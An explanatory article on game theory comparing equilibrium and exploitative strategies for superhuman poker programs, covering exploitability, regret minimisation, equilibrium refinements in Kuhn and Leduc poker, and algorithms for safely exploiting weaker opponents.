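# Equilibrium versus exploitative play by superhuman game agents against weaker opponents

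## Equilibrium, best response and how play is measured

A player in a competitive game can use an equilibrium strategy or an exploitative one. An equilibrium strategy is one that no opponent can beat on average, and it takes no account of who the opponent is. An exploitative strategy aims to win as much as possible from one particular opponent, whose habits the player has to know or guess. The choice matters most when one player is much stronger than the other, because the weaker player makes many errors and the stronger one could in principle profit from each of them. Programs are now much stronger than people in many games. According to *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), the superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to detect an opponent's weaknesses.

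Rock-paper-scissors illustrates both principles. Suppose one player always plays Rock. An opponent who picks Rock, Paper and Scissors at random, each with probability 1/3, wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties the rest, for an average gain of zero. That average stays the same whatever the first player does, so equal mixing cannot lose in the long run, but in this game it cannot win either. Always playing Paper wins every round until the other player switches to Scissors, and then loses every round. Brown and Sandholm describe a natural compromise, in which the player starts with the equilibrium strategy and shifts to Paper once the opponent's habit is clear. They add that, except in certain restricted cases, this shift leaves the player open to exploitation, because the opponent can change strategy at any moment.

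### Value, exploitability and exploitation

Rock-paper-scissors and two-player poker are zero-sum games, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A strategy gives a probability for each available action in every situation where the player might have to act. In rock-paper-scissors, a strategy is three probabilities. σ₁ denotes a strategy of player 1, σ₂ a strategy of player 2, and u₁(σ₁, σ₂) player 1's average payoff when they play these strategies. A best response to σ₂ is a strategy for player 1 that maximizes this payoff against σ₂. For example, always playing Paper is the best response to always playing Rock.

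Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by changing alone. A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but all of them give player 1 the same average payoff, v₁, and this number is the value of the game. For rock-paper-scissors it is zero. An equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value, and the reason is short. Let σ₁\* and σ₂\* be in equilibrium. Player 2 cannot earn more against σ₁\* than σ₂\* earns. Player 2's earnings are player 1's losses, so no strategy of player 2 can push player 1 below v₁:

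u₁(σ₁\*, σ₂) ≥ v₁ for every σ₂

This argument does not depend on the actual opponent, so an equilibrium player needs no knowledge of the other side. The two players also don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play, because two strategies taken from different equilibria of a zero-sum game still form an equilibrium when played against each other, as Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling note in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. These guarantees do not hold with three or more players, so the designers of the six-player poker program Pluribus had to work without them.

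Most strategies that people or programs actually use are not equilibrium strategies, and exploitability measures how far they fall short. It is the gap between the value of the game and what the strategy earns against the worst opponent for it:

ex(σ₁) = v₁ − min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

Exploitation measures success against one given opponent, again relative to the value:

u₁(σ₁, σ₂) − v₁

Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, define the two side by side, and the similar names hide a real difference. Exploitability belongs to a strategy on its own. Exploitation belongs to a strategy and an opponent together. Rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, gives these figures:

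| Strategy | Exploitability | Exploitation of always-Rock |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 0 | 0 |
| Always Paper | 1 | 1 |
| Always Rock | 1 | 0 |
| Always Scissors | 1 | −1 |
| Coin flip each round between Paper and equal mixing | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In rock-paper-scissors, always playing Rock, always playing Paper and always playing Scissors are equally exploitable strategies, but against an opponent who always plays Rock, Paper wins every round, Rock draws and Scissors loses. Mixing the three moves equally does as well against that opponent on average as always playing Rock does, even though no opponent can beat the equal mix on average and anyone can beat always Rock. A match between two strategies can therefore end level even when one has a serious weakness, because the other may not exploit it.

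The coin flip is a partial hedge that keeps half of Paper's winnings. It is 1/2-safe, where a strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. Johanson and Bowling treat such coin flips as the baseline for any method of exploitation. Playing the best response more often increases both winnings and risk, and a better method should win more for the same risk.

### Hidden information and a hand of hold'em

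Poker players hold private cards, so the player to act cannot tell apart situations that differ only in the opponent's cards. Game theorists call a group of such situations an information set, and a strategy must give each action the same probability in every situation in the set. The opponent's bets give some evidence about the hidden cards, but what a bet reveals depends on what the opponent believes about the player's own cards, and that belief depends in turn on how the player has bet. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) explains that, because of this circularity, a program cannot easily analyse a poker situation in isolation, the way a chess program analyses a position that both players can see in full. The circularity also makes randomness useful. If a player bet only with strong cards, the opponent could easily decide to fold, so a good strategy bets with some weak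 cards too.

Much of the research on equilibrium and exploitation uses heads-up hold'em, the two-player form of Texas hold'em. Before the deal, one player (the dealer) puts in a small forced bet, the small blind, and the other puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three public cards are then dealt face up, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting each time. On their turn, a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by matching it and adding more. If nobody folds, both players show their cards, and whoever makes the better five-card hand from their private cards and the public cards wins the pot. The players swap the dealer's role for the next hand.

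In limit hold'em every bet has a fixed size and a round allows at most four bets, while in no-limit hold'em a player can bet any amount up to the whole stack. The Annual Computer Poker Competition gives each player a stack of 200 big blinds and resets it after every hand, so each hand is an independent sample of the same game.

### Units

The usual unit for results is mbb/game, thousandths of a big blind won per hand. Older papers on limit hold'em use mb/h, thousandths of a small bet per hand, where the small bet is the fixed bet of the first two rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 in either unit. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* explains that such a player loses 1,000 as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, and the roles alternate. Any strategy that loses more than 750 to some opponent would do better against that opponent by immediately folding every hand.

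A common rule of thumb is that a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/game. Luck makes even differences of that size hard to detect. Johanson and Bowling report that the result of a single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 6,000 millibets, and it can take more than a million hands to establish an advantage of 10 millibets per hand with 95 per cent confidence.

A player's seat also affects the figures. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts the value of limit hold'em to the dealer at between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/game. An equilibrium player in the other seat therefore expects to lose about that much to a perfect opponent. Over a pair of hands with the seats reversed, the advantage cancels and the value is zero. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) therefore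 defines a poker program's exploitability as the average of what a worst-case opponent wins from it in each of the two seats. When people say that an equilibrium strategy "cannot lose" at poker, they mean that it does not lose on average over both seats, though it can still lose in a single session.

### How programs compute an equilibrium

Limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰. Programmers have usually handled games this large by abstraction, which means solving a smaller version of the game that treats similar situations or bets as the same. For example, a program can play a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight alike, and it can consider just a few bet sizes because a bet of $201 hardly differs from a bet of $200. Johanson and Bowling describe an abstraction of limit hold'em that sorts the cards into five groups at each stage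 of the deal. It cuts the game from 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states to 6.45 × 10⁹, few enough for a computer of the time to find a best response in roughly ten minutes.

The standard way to find an equilibrium of the smaller game is counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The program uses no records of real opponents. It plays against itself, at first randomly. After each round, it calculates how much better or worse each available action would have done than the strategy it was using at each decision. It adds these differences to a running total for each action, called its regret, and then chooses among actions with positive regret in proportion to that regret. An action that would have done well becomes more frequent until the opposing copy adjusts and the action stops doing well. The strategies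 may keep shifting from round to round, but their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. If both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning the average strategies.

The guarantee covers only the game that the program has solved. Zinkevich and colleagues computed a strategy that was exploitable for just 2.2 mb/h within its own abstraction, but cautioned that an opponent outside the abstraction might still exploit it. Moravčík and colleagues report tests of four abstraction-based no-limit hold'em programs designed to approximate an equilibrium, including leading entrants in the 2016 competition. All four could be beaten for over 3,000 mbb/game, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

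### Superhuman play and near-equilibrium play

A program is superhuman if it beats the best people, and near equilibrium if no opponent, human or machine, could beat it by much. Polaris, a limit hold'em program from the University of Alberta, narrowly won a match against professionals in 2008. Bowling and colleagues give its exploitability as 235 mbb/game, between four and five times what a professional hopes to win. So a strategy existed that would have beaten Polaris heavily, but its human opponents did not find it. Researchers could not calculate the exploitability figure at the time, because the method that made this practical for limit hold'em dates from 2011.

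Cepheus, a later program from the same university, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game. Bowling and colleagues regard limit hold'em as "essentially solved" below 1 mbb/game, a threshold they derive from a human lifetime of play. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. If the standard deviation is five big blinds per hand, the standard deviation of the lifetime average is about 0.64 mbb/game. The usual one-sided margin for 95 per cent confidence is 1.64 times that, or slightly more than 1 mbb/game. Cepheus's exploitability is below that margin, so even this player could not show with 95 per cent confidence that Cepheus falls short of an exact equilibrium.

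Lower exploitability does not always lead to better results against ordinary opponents. Johanson and colleagues measured the worst-case performance of more than three dozen limit hold'em strategies. Finer abstractions brought the strategies closer to equilibrium, but the less exploitable strategies did not always do better in tournaments. A tournament tests a program only against the opponents who enter, and few of them will be looking for its worst weakness.

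No-limit hold'em is too large for anyone to compute exploitability exactly, so researchers use local best response, a program that searches a limited set of replies for one that does well against the strategy under test. Its winnings are a lower limit on the strategy's exploitability. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* reports that two competition programs, Act1 and Slumbot, were within 20 mbb/game of each other in direct play, but by this test Act1 was 1,300 mbb/game less exploitable. Against DeepStack itself, local best response lost at least 350 mbb/game in every setting tried. That is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the crude weaknesses of the abstraction-based programs, but a more sophisticated search might still find a way to beat it. The same uncertainty applies to Libratus, the other well-known two-player no-limit program of that period, because its victories over professionals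 establish that it was superhuman but don't measure how far it was from equilibrium.

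## What an equilibrium strategy wins from an opponent's mistakes

An equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game, and against many opponents it earns more. The extra comes from one source: actions by the opponent that are not best responses to it. To see why, take an equilibrium strategy σ₁\* and an opponent who mixes several complete plans for playing the game, using each plan s with probability σ₂(s). The equilibrium player's gain over the value is a weighted average of the gains against the separate plans:

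u₁(σ₁\*, σ₂) − v₁ = Σ σ₂(s) · [u₁(σ₁\*, s) − v₁]

No bracket can be negative, because σ₁\* earns at least v₁ against every plan. A bracket is zero if s is a best response to σ₁\* and positive if it isn't. So whenever the opponent uses a bad plan, they lose a fixed amount and the equilibrium player gains it, even without noticing the mistake.

An equilibrium strategy gains nothing from other errors. If the opponent also played an equilibrium strategy, the sum would be zero. Since none of its terms is negative, the term for each plan the opponent might play would also be zero. Every plan that appears in one of the opponent's equilibrium strategies is therefore a best response to σ₁\*. An opponent can mix these plans in any proportions, however wrong, and still hold the equilibrium player to the value of the game.

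### Rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth action, T, which loses one point to Rock, Paper or Scissors. T never helps, so the value of the game is still zero and equal mixing is still the equilibrium strategy. This opponent plays Rock 40 per cent of the time, Paper 30, Scissors 20 and T 10.

| Strategy | Against Rock (40%) | Against Paper (30%) | Against Scissors (20%) | Against T (10%) | Average per round |
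|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.10 |
| Always Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0.30 |

Equal mixing earns 0.10 a round, all of it from T. Always playing Paper earns the same 0.10 from T, plus 0.20 because the opponent plays Rock twice as often as Scissors. Always playing Rock and always playing Scissors both average zero against this opponent, so Paper is the best response. A player who mixes equally therefore gives up 0.20 a round by ignoring how the opponent plays.

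The winnings an equilibrium player gives up depend on opponent errors that don't affect its own score. If the opponent replaced every Paper and Scissors with Rock and kept T at 10 per cent, equal mixing would still earn 0.10 per round, while always playing Paper would earn a full point. But always playing Paper still has an exploitability of 1. Over many rounds, a player can use the points collected from T, which theorists call gifts, to offset a limited amount of this risk.

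### Kuhn poker

Poker also has both kinds of error, and in a very small version of the game we can calculate them exactly. Kuhn (1950), in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, devised a game with three cards, here called Jack, Queen and King. Each player antes one unit and receives one card. The first player can bet one unit or pass. If the first player bets, the second can call or fold. If the first player passes, the second can either pass, which ends the hand, or bet, in which case the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The loser pays two units if a bet was called and one unit otherwise.

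Even this game allows 27 complete plans for the first player and 64 for the second. Kuhn first discarded obviously bad play, such as calling with the lowest card or folding the highest, and then actions that could not help against an opponent who avoids such play. This leaves eight plans for the first player and four for the second.

The first player has a whole family of equilibrium strategies, one for each number γ between 0 and 1:

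- With the King, bet with probability γ. After passing, call any bet.
- With the Jack, bet with probability γ/3. After passing, fold to any bet.
- With the Queen, always pass at first, then call a bet with probability (1 + γ)/3.

The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. They always bet or call with the King. With the Jack, they bluff one time in three after a pass and fold to a bet. With the Queen, they pass after a pass and call a bet one time in three. The value of the game is −1/18 to the first player, who has the disadvantage of acting first.

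Suppose that the second player always calls a bet with the Queen, instead of a third of the time, and makes no other error. This mistake loses nothing against an equilibrium strategy. The first player bets the King three times as often as the Jack, so a second player who holds the Queen and faces a bet is up against the King three times out of four. Calling wins two units a quarter of the time and loses two units otherwise, for an average loss of one unit, and folding also loses one unit. Because the first player's proportion of bluffs makes calling and folding equally good, the second player cannot gain by calling more or less often, and the first player cannot profit when the second player calls far too much.

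A formula covers all such errors. Let α be the probability that the first player bets the Jack and β the probability of calling with the Queen. Let ξ be the probability that the second player bluffs with the Jack and η the probability of calling with the Queen. If both players avoid the bad actions that Kuhn discarded, averaging over the six possible deals gives the first player

(1/6) · [α(1 − 3η) + β(3ξ − 1) − ξ(1 + γ) + γη]

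Setting α = γ/3 and β = (1 + γ)/3 makes ξ and η cancel, which leaves −1/18. So no equilibrium strategy gains anything when the second player bluffs or calls at the wrong rate. But if η = 1 and ξ = 1/3, the first player's best response is to always bet the King and never bluff with the Jack, which earns +1/18, while equilibrium play still earns −1/18.

In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) created six weak opponents for the second seat by choosing values of ξ and η at random, one pair for each of the six possible best responses. Every equilibrium strategy loses 1/18 (about 0.056) per hand to each of them. By the formula above, the best responses earn between −0.013 and +0.100 per hand, and five of the six are profitable.

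Calling a bet with the Jack is a different sort of error because the Jack always loses a showdown, so the call loses two units where a fold would lose one. The second player holds the Jack against the King in one deal out of six, and an equilibrium first player then bets with probability γ. A second player who always calls with the Jack therefore loses an extra γ/6 per hand. At γ = 1, this raises the first player's result from −1/18 to +1/9.

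Even then, equilibrium play wins only part of what is available. The best response to this opponent earns 2/9 because it also bets with the Queen, which no equilibrium strategy does, and the opponent may call with the Jack.

### Equilibrium strategies that win different amounts

At γ = 0, the same calls with the Jack cost nothing, because the first player never bets and the second player has no bet to call. All the equilibrium strategies have the same guarantee, but they win different amounts from a weak opponent. The table shows how much each habit costs the second player per hand against an equilibrium first player, assuming the second player always follows the habit and otherwise plays correctly.

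| Second player's habit | Cost per hand | At γ = 0 | At γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a bet with the Jack | γ/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Folds the King to a bet | γ/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Passes with the King after a pass | (1 + γ)/18 | 1/18 | 1/9 |
| Bets the Queen after a pass | (1 − γ)/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Bluffs with the Jack at the wrong rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls with the Queen at the wrong rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

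A first player should choose γ = 1 against an opponent expected to make bad calls and γ = 0 against one expected to bet the Queen, so no member of the family is best against every opponent. All of them have zero exploitability, so exploitability cannot be used to choose between them. This is one reason why, as Davis (2015) notes in a master's thesis, exploitability can correlate poorly with results in direct play.

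A player can recognise some of these errors without knowing any equilibrium, because they are dominated. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the opponent might do and better against something. For example, folding the Jack to a bet dominates calling with it. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds dominated actions in time polynomial in the size of the game. But the dominated actions are not always the ones an equilibrium strategy punishes. Calling with the Jack loses nothing extra against the equilibrium strategy with γ = 0. That strategy heavily punishes betting the Queen after a pass, which is not dominated in the full game because it would make sense against an opponent who calls with the Jack.

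The equilibrium strategies also differ in how much they reveal about an opponent. Hoehn and colleagues had a program play one of them while it estimated the opponent's habits, then switch to a best response. Starting with a strategy with γ above 0.7 typically gave better results against every opponent they tried, because it explored the opponent's play more effectively.

### Refinements

A player following an ordinary equilibrium strategy can play carelessly after the opponent makes a mistake, because the player has already secured the value of the game and the definition of equilibrium does not require doing any better. As Farina and Sandholm put it in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, equilibrium does not guarantee rational play in parts of a game that the players reach only through mistakes. To address this problem, game theorists have proposed several rules, called refinements,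 for choosing among equilibria.

*Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, 2014) distinguishes mistakes an opponent has already made from those the opponent may still make. In one example, player 1 chooses among three actions. Action *a* is a blunder that lets player 2 take either one point or two. Action *b* ends the game at zero. Action *c* lets player 2 choose between zero and giving player 1 a point. Both *b* and *c* are equilibrium choices, since a perfect player 2 would concede nothing after *c*. But *c* is never worse than *b*, and it wins a point if player 2 errs. An equilibrium strategy for player 2 may take just one point after *a*, since a perfect player 1 would never choose *a*.

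The simplest refinement, undominated equilibrium, excludes equilibria that contain weakly dominated strategies. In the example, it requires player 1 to choose *c* and player 2 to take both points after *a*. Čermák and colleagues compute such an equilibrium with two linear programs. The first finds the value of the game. The second finds the strategy that earns the most against an opponent who plays at random while still guaranteeing that value.

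For the first player in Kuhn poker, this procedure gives γ = 1. Against a second player who chooses every action with probability 1/2, that strategy earns 1/6 per hand, while γ = 0 earns 1/18 and the best response earns 1/2. Choosing the better equilibrium triples the winnings from this very weak opponent, but they are still only a third of what exploitation could earn.

A quasi-perfect equilibrium is stricter. Each choice the player makes must be optimal on the assumption that the opponent may make small mistakes, both earlier and later in the game. This still allows some careless play. In a variant of matching pennies, player 2 hides a coin as heads or tails, and player 1 wins a point for guessing correctly. Player 2 can also give player 1 an extra point before the guess, which is a mistake. A quasi-perfect player 1 may respond by always guessing heads. A player 2 who hid tails then loses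 nothing on the guess, but still does worse overall than by keeping the extra point.

A normal-form proper equilibrium rules this out by assuming that mistakes that lose more are much rarer than those that lose less. Player 1 then has to guess heads and tails equally often after the present as well. Each refinement thus contains a rough, general opponent model, which makes assumptions about mistakes but uses no observations of the actual opponent.

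### How much refinements add in practice

Čermák and colleagues compared the three refinements in three kinds of game. Leduc hold'em is a small poker game with six cards, two betting rounds and an ante of one unit. In Goofspiel, players bid their own cards for prize cards. In the version used here, they learn only who won each bid. The third kind was randomly generated game trees with three actions at each decision and three moves for each player.

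The imperfect opponents also came in three kinds. The first two played strategies from algorithms that the experimenters had stopped early. One algorithm was counterfactual regret minimisation, and the other was Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the quality of moves by sampling continuations. The third kind followed quantal response, a model of human error that gives each action a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff, so small mistakes are more common than large ones. The opponent plays at random when λ = 0 and close to equilibrium when λ is large.

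For each opponent, the experimenters calculated the best and worst results any equilibrium strategy could achieve, then compared the refinements with that range. The best and worst results differed significantly. The refinements usually came close to the best and beat an ordinary equilibrium strategy, but they hardly differed from one another. In Leduc hold'em, the largest gap between any two refinements was 0.00006 units against regret minimisation, 0.008 against tree search and 0.03 against quantal response. The last gap arose because the undominated strategy, which was computed against a random opponent, did especially well when λ was small.

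The quality of the opponent mattered more than the choice of refinement. In Leduc hold'em, the plotted results against regret-minimisation opponents vary by only a few thousandths of a unit, since those opponents were already close to equilibrium. Against quantal-response opponents, they vary by roughly half a unit. The structure of the game also mattered. In generated games where neither player could observe any of the other's moves, every equilibrium strategy earned the same, so refinement made no difference.

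In Goofspiel, the refinements fell somewhat further short of the best equilibrium against tree search. Čermák and colleagues explain that tree search had found the correct plans but mixed them incorrectly, but this can't be the whole explanation. If every plan in the mixture belonged to an equilibrium strategy of the opponent, all equilibrium strategies would earn exactly the value of the game and there would be no gap. Some of the plans must have been errors that only certain equilibrium strategies gain from.

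From these results, Čermák and colleagues conclude that a dramatically better refinement is unlikely and that the undominated equilibrium, the easiest to compute, is good enough for practical use. Tests of that refinement on slightly larger versions of Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel were consistent with this. The games were still tiny compared with Texas hold'em, because the methods for the stricter refinements could not handle larger ones. *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (2018) also attributes the neglect of refinements in practice to slow algorithms, and offers one several orders of magnitude faster. The comparison is also limited because its upper bound is the best *equilibrium* strategy, so it does not measure how much more a best response would have won, which in Kuhn poker can be a great deal.

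### Is equilibrium play merely defensive?

According to *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, an equilibrium strategy tends to be "overly conservative" against opponents of limited rationality because it does not actively exploit their weaknesses. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, objects that an equilibrium strategy ignores the data from repeated play against the same opponent.

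Ordinary rock-paper-scissors makes this criticism look stronger than it is. All three actions are best responses to equal mixing, so an opponent can't make an error that this strategy punishes. Brown and Sandholm point out that in more complex games, even working out how to tie with an equilibrium strategy may be difficult. To tie, a player has to choose a best response in every situation that arises. A hold'em player has to judge which hands to fold, call and raise with after every possible sequence of bets and public cards, and most people get many of these decisions wrong.

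A player who makes one mistake worth half a big blind every ten hands loses 50 mbb/game to an equilibrium opponent, which is as much as a professional usually hopes to win. The equilibrium player wins this money without modeling the opponent, needing time to learn, or risking exploitation. A program that only approximates an equilibrium has a weaker guarantee, but large or frequent errors by the opponent easily outweigh a small exploitability.

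Brown and Sandholm state that an equilibrium strategy wins in expectation if the opponent ever chooses suboptimal actions. This is true only if "suboptimal" means suboptimal against the equilibrium strategy itself. In Kuhn poker, a player who always calls with the Queen makes a serious error by any ordinary standard, but equilibrium play gains nothing from it.

How much equilibrium play fails to win therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the opponent makes. Against a hold'em player who folds every hand, it wins most of the money available, but always raising would win more because equilibrium play sometimes folds a bad hand before the opponent can fold. Against a player who picks sensible actions but bluffs or calls at the wrong rate, it may win nothing extra however long the match lasts, so Ganzfried's objection applies fully in this case.

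## Proofs about exploiting an opponent without risk

A player who leaves equilibrium play to exploit an opponent's habits normally gives up the guarantee of earning at least the value of the game on average. Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) recounts that Ganzfried and Sandholm once conjectured that this loss is unavoidable. They then disproved the conjecture in a 2012 conference paper, which they expanded into the journal article *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Their idea is that a player can exploit an opponent and keep the guarantee by risking only what the opponent has already given away.

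### When safe exploitation is possible

Suppose two players repeat a zero-sum game T times and see each other's actions after every round. A way of playing the T rounds is safe if its expected total payoff is at least T times the game's value against every opponent, including one who knows the player's method and reacts to all earlier play. Because safety applies to the whole match, a safe player may use a strategy in round 50 that a clever opponent would beat, as long as the first 49 rounds have covered the possible loss.

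An opponent's action is a gift if some equilibrium strategy earns more than the game's value against it. Only winnings from gifts can cover the possible loss from exploitative play. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that a player can safely deviate from playing an equilibrium strategy in every round if and only if the opponent has at least one gift available.

Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because equal mixing earns zero against Rock, Paper and Scissors alike. Suppose a player's method departs from equal mixing at some point, for example by favouring Paper after seeing Rock five times in a row. An opponent who knows this can mix equally until that point, play the best response for one round, and mix equally for the rest of the match. The player's expected payoff is zero in every round where the opponent mixes equally and negative in the other round. The expected total is therefore below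 zero, so any departure from equal mixing, however small or well founded, makes the method unsafe.

The same reasoning applies to any game without gifts. Until the player first departs from equilibrium, every action the opponent could take yields exactly the value of the game, so the opponent loses nothing by playing toward that departure. If a gift exists, the player can begin with an equilibrium strategy that gains from it. If the opponent then makes the gift, the player has a surplus and can risk that much in the next round.

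### A budget of expected winnings

Ganzfried and Sandholm turned this into an algorithm called Risk What You've Won in Expectation. The player keeps a budget k, which starts at zero, and an opponent model, which can be of any kind. Each round has three steps:

1. Among all strategies with exploitability at most k, choose the one that earns the most against the model.
2. Play it and observe the opponent's action a.
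3. Add u(σ, a) − v to the budget, where σ is the strategy just played, u(σ, a) is its expected payoff against a, and v is the value.

The budget can never become negative. A strategy with exploitability at most k earns at least v − k against any action, so step 3 removes at most k. After T rounds, the budget equals the total expected payoff minus T·v. Since the budget is at least zero, the total expected payoff is at least T·v, which is the definition of safety.

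In the four-action game, the opponent can also play T, a losing action. Playing Rock, Paper and Scissors with equal probability earns one point each time the opponent plays T. Always playing Paper has an exploitability of 1. The table shows results for a player whose best response, according to its model, is Paper.

| Round | Budget before | Player's strategy | Opponent's action | Expected payoff | Budget after |
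|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Equal mixing | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Equal mixing | T | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Paper | Rock | +1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | Equal mixing | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

The opponent's T in round 2 lets the player risk one round of Paper. Rock in round 3 allows another, and then two rounds of Scissors use up the budget. If the opponent had switched to Scissors immediately after the gift, the player could have played Paper for only one round. Either way, the player returns to equal mixing with an expected total of zero, which is the value of the game.

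A budget below 1 allows a partial shift. With k = 1/4, the player can move a probability of 1/4 from Scissors to Paper, which gives Rock 1/3, Paper 7/12 and Scissors 1/12. The opponent can then win at most 1/4 of a point on average.

The proof makes no assumption about the model. A bad model makes the player use the budget on the wrong counter-strategy, but it cannot lower the expected total below the guarantee. Other methods depend more heavily on what the player believes. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an algorithm that builds a set of possible opponent strategies and keeps its expected payoff above the value with high probability, because the set contains the real strategy with high probability. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) bounds how much payoff a player loses by acting on wrong beliefs about the opponent, compared with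 a best response to the opponent's true type.

### Why actual winnings are the wrong budget

Risking the points actually won so far is unsafe, as two rounds of plain rock-paper-scissors show. In the first round, the player chooses each move with equal probability. If that wins a point, the player risks it by playing Paper in the second round. After a tie or a loss, the player again chooses each move with equal probability.

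The first round has an expected payoff of zero. A third of the time, the player wins it and then plays Paper, and an opponent who knows the method plays Scissors and takes the point back. In the other two cases, the second round has an expected payoff of zero, so the expected total is −1/3. The total is negative because the player loses the point gained from a first-round win but doesn't, on average, recover the point lost in an equally likely first-round loss.

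The expected-winnings rule avoids the problem by averaging over the player's own random choice. Playing Rock, Paper and Scissors with equal probability against Rock adds zero to the budget, whichever move the player draws. A player can also be behind on points and still have a positive budget if the opponent gave gifts but the cards or coin flips went badly.

### Saving the budget

Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed two other algorithms that keep a budget but use it differently. In Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible, the player uses whichever equilibrium strategy does best against the model until the budget covers the exploitability of a full best response, and then switches to that best response. In Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation, the player saves the gifts and begins to exploit only near the end, when the budget covers the worst possible loss over all the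 remaining rounds.

Saving gives the player more time to observe, but it can give up most of the possible gain. Suppose the four-action game lasts 1,000 rounds against the opponent from the earlier example, who plays T a tenth of the time and Rock twice as often as Scissors. Equal mixing would earn about 100 points and constant Paper about 300. A player who saves collects about one point every ten rounds, so the budget covers playing Paper in all the remaining rounds only after about round 909, and the total is about 118 points.

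A player who risks the budget at once, and whose model correctly recommends Paper, can start playing it after the opponent's first T. The opponent's Rocks and Ts then add to the budget faster than the Scissors reduce it. The budget may hit zero, forcing the player to wait for another gift, but on average this player mixes equally for only about 17 rounds and earns about 297 points. The difference arises because successful exploitation adds expected winnings to the budget, which allows more exploitation, whereas the saver's budget grows only through gifts to the equilibrium strategy.

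### Hidden cards

A poker player who sees an opponent call with a Jack learns only what that opponent did with one card in one situation. To apply the budget rule, the player needs the expected payoff against the opponent's whole strategy for the hand, including what the opponent would have done with other cards or after other bets.

Ganzfried and Sandholm assume the worst about everything the player did not see. If the opponent's card is revealed at the end, the player calculates the most damaging strategy the opponent could have used that takes the observed actions with that card. The budget changes by the player's expected payoff against this strategy, minus the value of the game. The opponent's real strategy also fits the observation, so it cannot be more damaging than the calculated one, and the player never adds more to the budget than the opponent has given away on average. If a fold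 leaves the card hidden, the player must also assume the opponent held whichever card is least favourable to the player.

In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player uses the equilibrium strategy with γ = 1, bets the King, and sees the second player call and show the Jack. Against an opponent who always makes this call and otherwise plays perfectly, that equilibrium strategy earns 1/6 more than the value, so the budget rises by 1/6. A best response to this opponent is to bet every King and Queen and never bet the Jack. This best response has an exploitability of 1/9, so the increase from one revealed mistake is enough to play it for one hand, with 1/18 left over.

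This caution makes the budget grow more slowly. Even if the second player always calls with the Jack, the deal that exposes the mistake occurs only once in six hands. Each exposure adds 1/6, so the budget grows by an average of 1/36 per hand. The rule does not let the player risk the other five-sixths of the expected gain, even though those winnings are real.

### Experiments in Kuhn poker

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their algorithms against four classes of opponent. Jeary and Turrini tested modified versions of the algorithms against the same four classes. The random opponent chooses every action with equal probability. The sophisticated opponent's action probabilities stay within 0.2 of those of a near-equilibrium strategy at each decision. The dynamic opponent plays randomly for 100 hands, apparently offering many gifts, and then switches to a best response for 900. The last opponent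 plays a near-equilibrium strategy throughout.

Jeary and Turrini's exploiting player acted first in a version of Kuhn poker with six cards instead of three. They repeated each 1,000-hand match 40,000 times. The table gives average winnings per hand when the player began with a strategy that was computed for the full six-card game and had a worst-case result of −0.0611. The margins of error are at most 0.0006.

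| Method | Random | Sophisticated | Dynamic | Near-equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy only | 0.1407 | −0.0376 | −0.0412 | −0.0611 |
| Save, then exploit at the end | 0.1717 | −0.0370 | −0.0420 | −0.0611 |
| Exploit fully when the budget allows | 0.2017 | −0.0366 | −0.0397 | −0.0611 |
| Risk what has been won in expectation | 0.2701 | −0.0360 | −0.0352 | −0.0609 |

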